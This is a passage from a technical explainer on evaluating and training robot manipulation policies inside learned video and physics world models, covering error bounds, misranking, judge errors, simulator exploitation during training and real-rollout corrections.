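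Zhan and colleagues' analysis of recorded comparisons used two coverage coefficients, one for human answers and one for the effects of actions. Imagined rollouts remove the first from Sim-OPRL's bound, because the program can generate whatever people need to compare, but the second remains because the world model is still learned from recordings.

A poor world model also makes people answer more questions. If ε is the error an engineer will accept and ε(model) is the part due to the world model, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to

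1 / [ε − ε(model)]²

Suppose the engineer accepts an error of 20 points. If the world model accounts for 10 of them, 10 remain. If it accounts for 18, only 2 remain, and people have to make 25 times as many comparisons. If it accounts for 20 or more, this bound no longer guarantees an acceptable error, however many comparisons people make.

### Testing policies inside video models

The world model in the apple test predicted images of 96 by 72 pixels. By 2025, developers had started running robot policies inside much larger video models. In *WorldGym* (2025), a test begins with a real image of the scene and an instruction. The policy chooses an action, the video model generates what the camera would see next, and the policy responds with another action. After up to 40 steps, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, judges whether the robot succeeded.

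*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses Google's Veo video model to generate rollouts. Wan and colleagues, who call the system VeoEval, report that a person judges each rollout. The tests include unfamiliar scenes and scenes meant to provoke unsafe behaviour, which would be risky to set up around a real arm.

These systems mostly collect success labels and ratings, not comparisons, but their results are still relevant to comparison training. If the videos incorrectly show whether the cup fell, they will also mislead a person comparing two of them.

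Checking a world model's video against reality requires real rollouts. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) describes such a check for five world models, using three policies and 17 tasks. Each policy starts from ten images per task and runs three times from each. The researchers then calculate how closely simulated success rates track real-robot success rates across the 51 combinations of policy and task.

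Simulated success rates can correlate closely with real ones and still be wrong. If three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 40% of simulated attempts and in 50%, 30% and 10% of real ones, the correlation is perfect, but the simulation overstates every success rate by 30 percentage points. Such a simulation is good enough for choosing the best policy, but not for deciding whether that policy is ready to use in a real kitchen.

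The WorldGym judge in this check also receives only the first, middle and last frames of each rollout. These may be enough to tell whether the cup reached the shelf, but the judge could miss a hard knock between two frames if it left no visible trace.

### When the video succeeds and the robot would fail

Suppose the gripper closes a few millimetres short of the cup's handle. The real gripper would lift nothing, but the video model may show the cup rising because that is what happens in most recordings after the gripper closes. Wan and colleagues explain that this makes a policy look better than it is. They use the term "outcome preservation" for whether a generated rollout ends in the same success or failure as the real one would.

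If a video model wrongly shows the same fraction of each policy's failures as successes, the policies' ranking stays the same. Suppose policy A really succeeds in 60% of attempts and policy B in 50%. If the video model shows 30% of failures as successes, the policies appear to succeed in 72% and 65% of attempts, so A still ranks higher. But B's failures may mostly be near misses, which the video model can easily turn into successes. If it shows 10% of A's failures and 50% of B's as successes, A appears to succeed in 64% of attempts and B in 75%, so the engineer picks the worse policy.

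The survey of video models similarly warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations. WorldGym and a related system, WorldEval, were validated by whether they ranked policies in the same order as real tests did, and the survey notes that such agreement depends on the policies tested. The samples can also be small. WorldEval ranked four policies, which random guessing would put in the right order once in 24 attempts on average.

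The judge can also make mistakes. Wan and colleagues describe a test in the GE-Sim 2.0 system, in which one automatic judge assessed both generated and recorded video of the same tasks. The judge's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between the two, which the system's developers attribute to visual errors introduced by the world model. Wan and colleagues also point out that nobody had measured the judge's error on generated video for WorldGym and WorldEval.

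*GigaWorld-1* (2026) treats agreement with real success as the main goal and visual realism as secondary. Its world model learned from real robot recordings, rollouts from robot policies, first-person videos and simulated data. People rate long generated rollouts on a four-level scale that covers both task success and video quality, and a vision-language model learns to reproduce their ratings. According to Wan and colleagues, the accompanying benchmark covers seven world models and 324,000 rollouts, far more than people could watch. Because the rating combines success and quality, you can't tell from a low score whether the policy failed or the video was poor.

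### Rebuilding recorded scenes

RobotArena ∞ turns a frame from a recorded robot video into a scene for a physics simulator. One program identifies the objects, another builds three-dimensional models of them, and a vision-language model estimates their physical properties. The software also adjusts the simulated robot's controller until the gripper follows the recorded movements. The simulator then uses the equations of physics to calculate how the objects move.

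Six policies attempted the same tasks in these scenes, and people recruited online compared videos of the attempts without knowing which policy was which. They also had to explain their choices, and Jangir and colleagues found that this made their answers more accurate. The ranking used 8,749 comparisons. If each comparison had required two new rollouts on a real arm, as in RoboArena, the project would have needed 17,498 rollouts, or 583 hours at two minutes each.

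The human ranking exactly matched a vision-language model's. But both judged simulated behaviour, so the match doesn't show whether the simulator was accurate. To check that, Jangir and colleagues recreated one task, putting a carrot on a plate, and ran three policies in simulation and on a real robot. Two succeeded in both settings and one failed in both. If each real result had been a coin toss, all three would have matched one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence that the simulator was accurate.

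The policies' scores depended heavily on the choice of scenes. All the policies scored much higher in four scenes from an older benchmark than in 70 of RobotArena ∞'s scenes, though both sets drew on the same collection of robot recordings. X-VLA, one of the two best policies overall, scored zero in scenes built from another collection, where RoboVLM led with 19%. Thousands of comparisons in a narrow set of scenes could therefore produce a precise ranking that doesn't hold elsewhere.

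### Training inside a world model

Both RobotArena ∞ and VeoEval evaluate finished policies. Training requires a more accurate simulator, because a policy in training will learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

Suppose one grip in a thousand makes the video model show a successful placement every time, although the real gripper would drop the cup. Ordinary grips succeed half the time, both in the video and in reality. In an evaluation, the faulty grip raises the simulated success rate by only 0.05 percentage points. In training, it succeeds in the video twice as often as the others, so suppose each round of training doubles the odds that the policy uses it. After ten rounds, the policy uses it in about half of its attempts. By then, the simulated success rate has risen from 50% to 75%, while the real one has fallen to 25%.

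Wan and colleagues likewise argue that a judge that is accurate on average can be good enough for ranking policies, but a judge that supplies a training reward must have no errors that a policy can exploit. People comparing rollouts can catch some of these errors, such as a cup visibly jumping into the gripper, but not a faulty placement that looks entirely normal.

*World-Gymnast* (2026) trains policies by reinforcement learning inside a world model, then tests them on real WidowX arms at a site where another policy resets the scene. For evaluations in WorldGym, a vision-language model judges each rollout five times and the majority decides. If each judgment has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. But if the video shows a success that wouldn't happen on the real robot, all five judgments will probably be wrong.

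A training test can also be run without a real robot. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) trains a world model and a reward model on rollouts from a physics simulator, freezes both, and trains a policy inside the world model. It then runs the policy in the original simulator. This measures how much performance the policy loses by training on the world model's predictions, but not the further loss on hardware, which the benchmark evaluates separately.

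A few real rollouts can correct a simulated estimate. Wan and colleagues describe SureSim, which runs a small number of trials both in simulation and on the robot, then shifts the simulated success rate by the average difference. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated attempts. In 20 paired trials, it succeeds 16 times in simulation and 12 times on the robot. That is a difference of 20 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 60%, though it is still rough with only 20 pairs. Wan and colleagues add that the correction would have to be recalculated after further training, which takes new rollouts on the robot.
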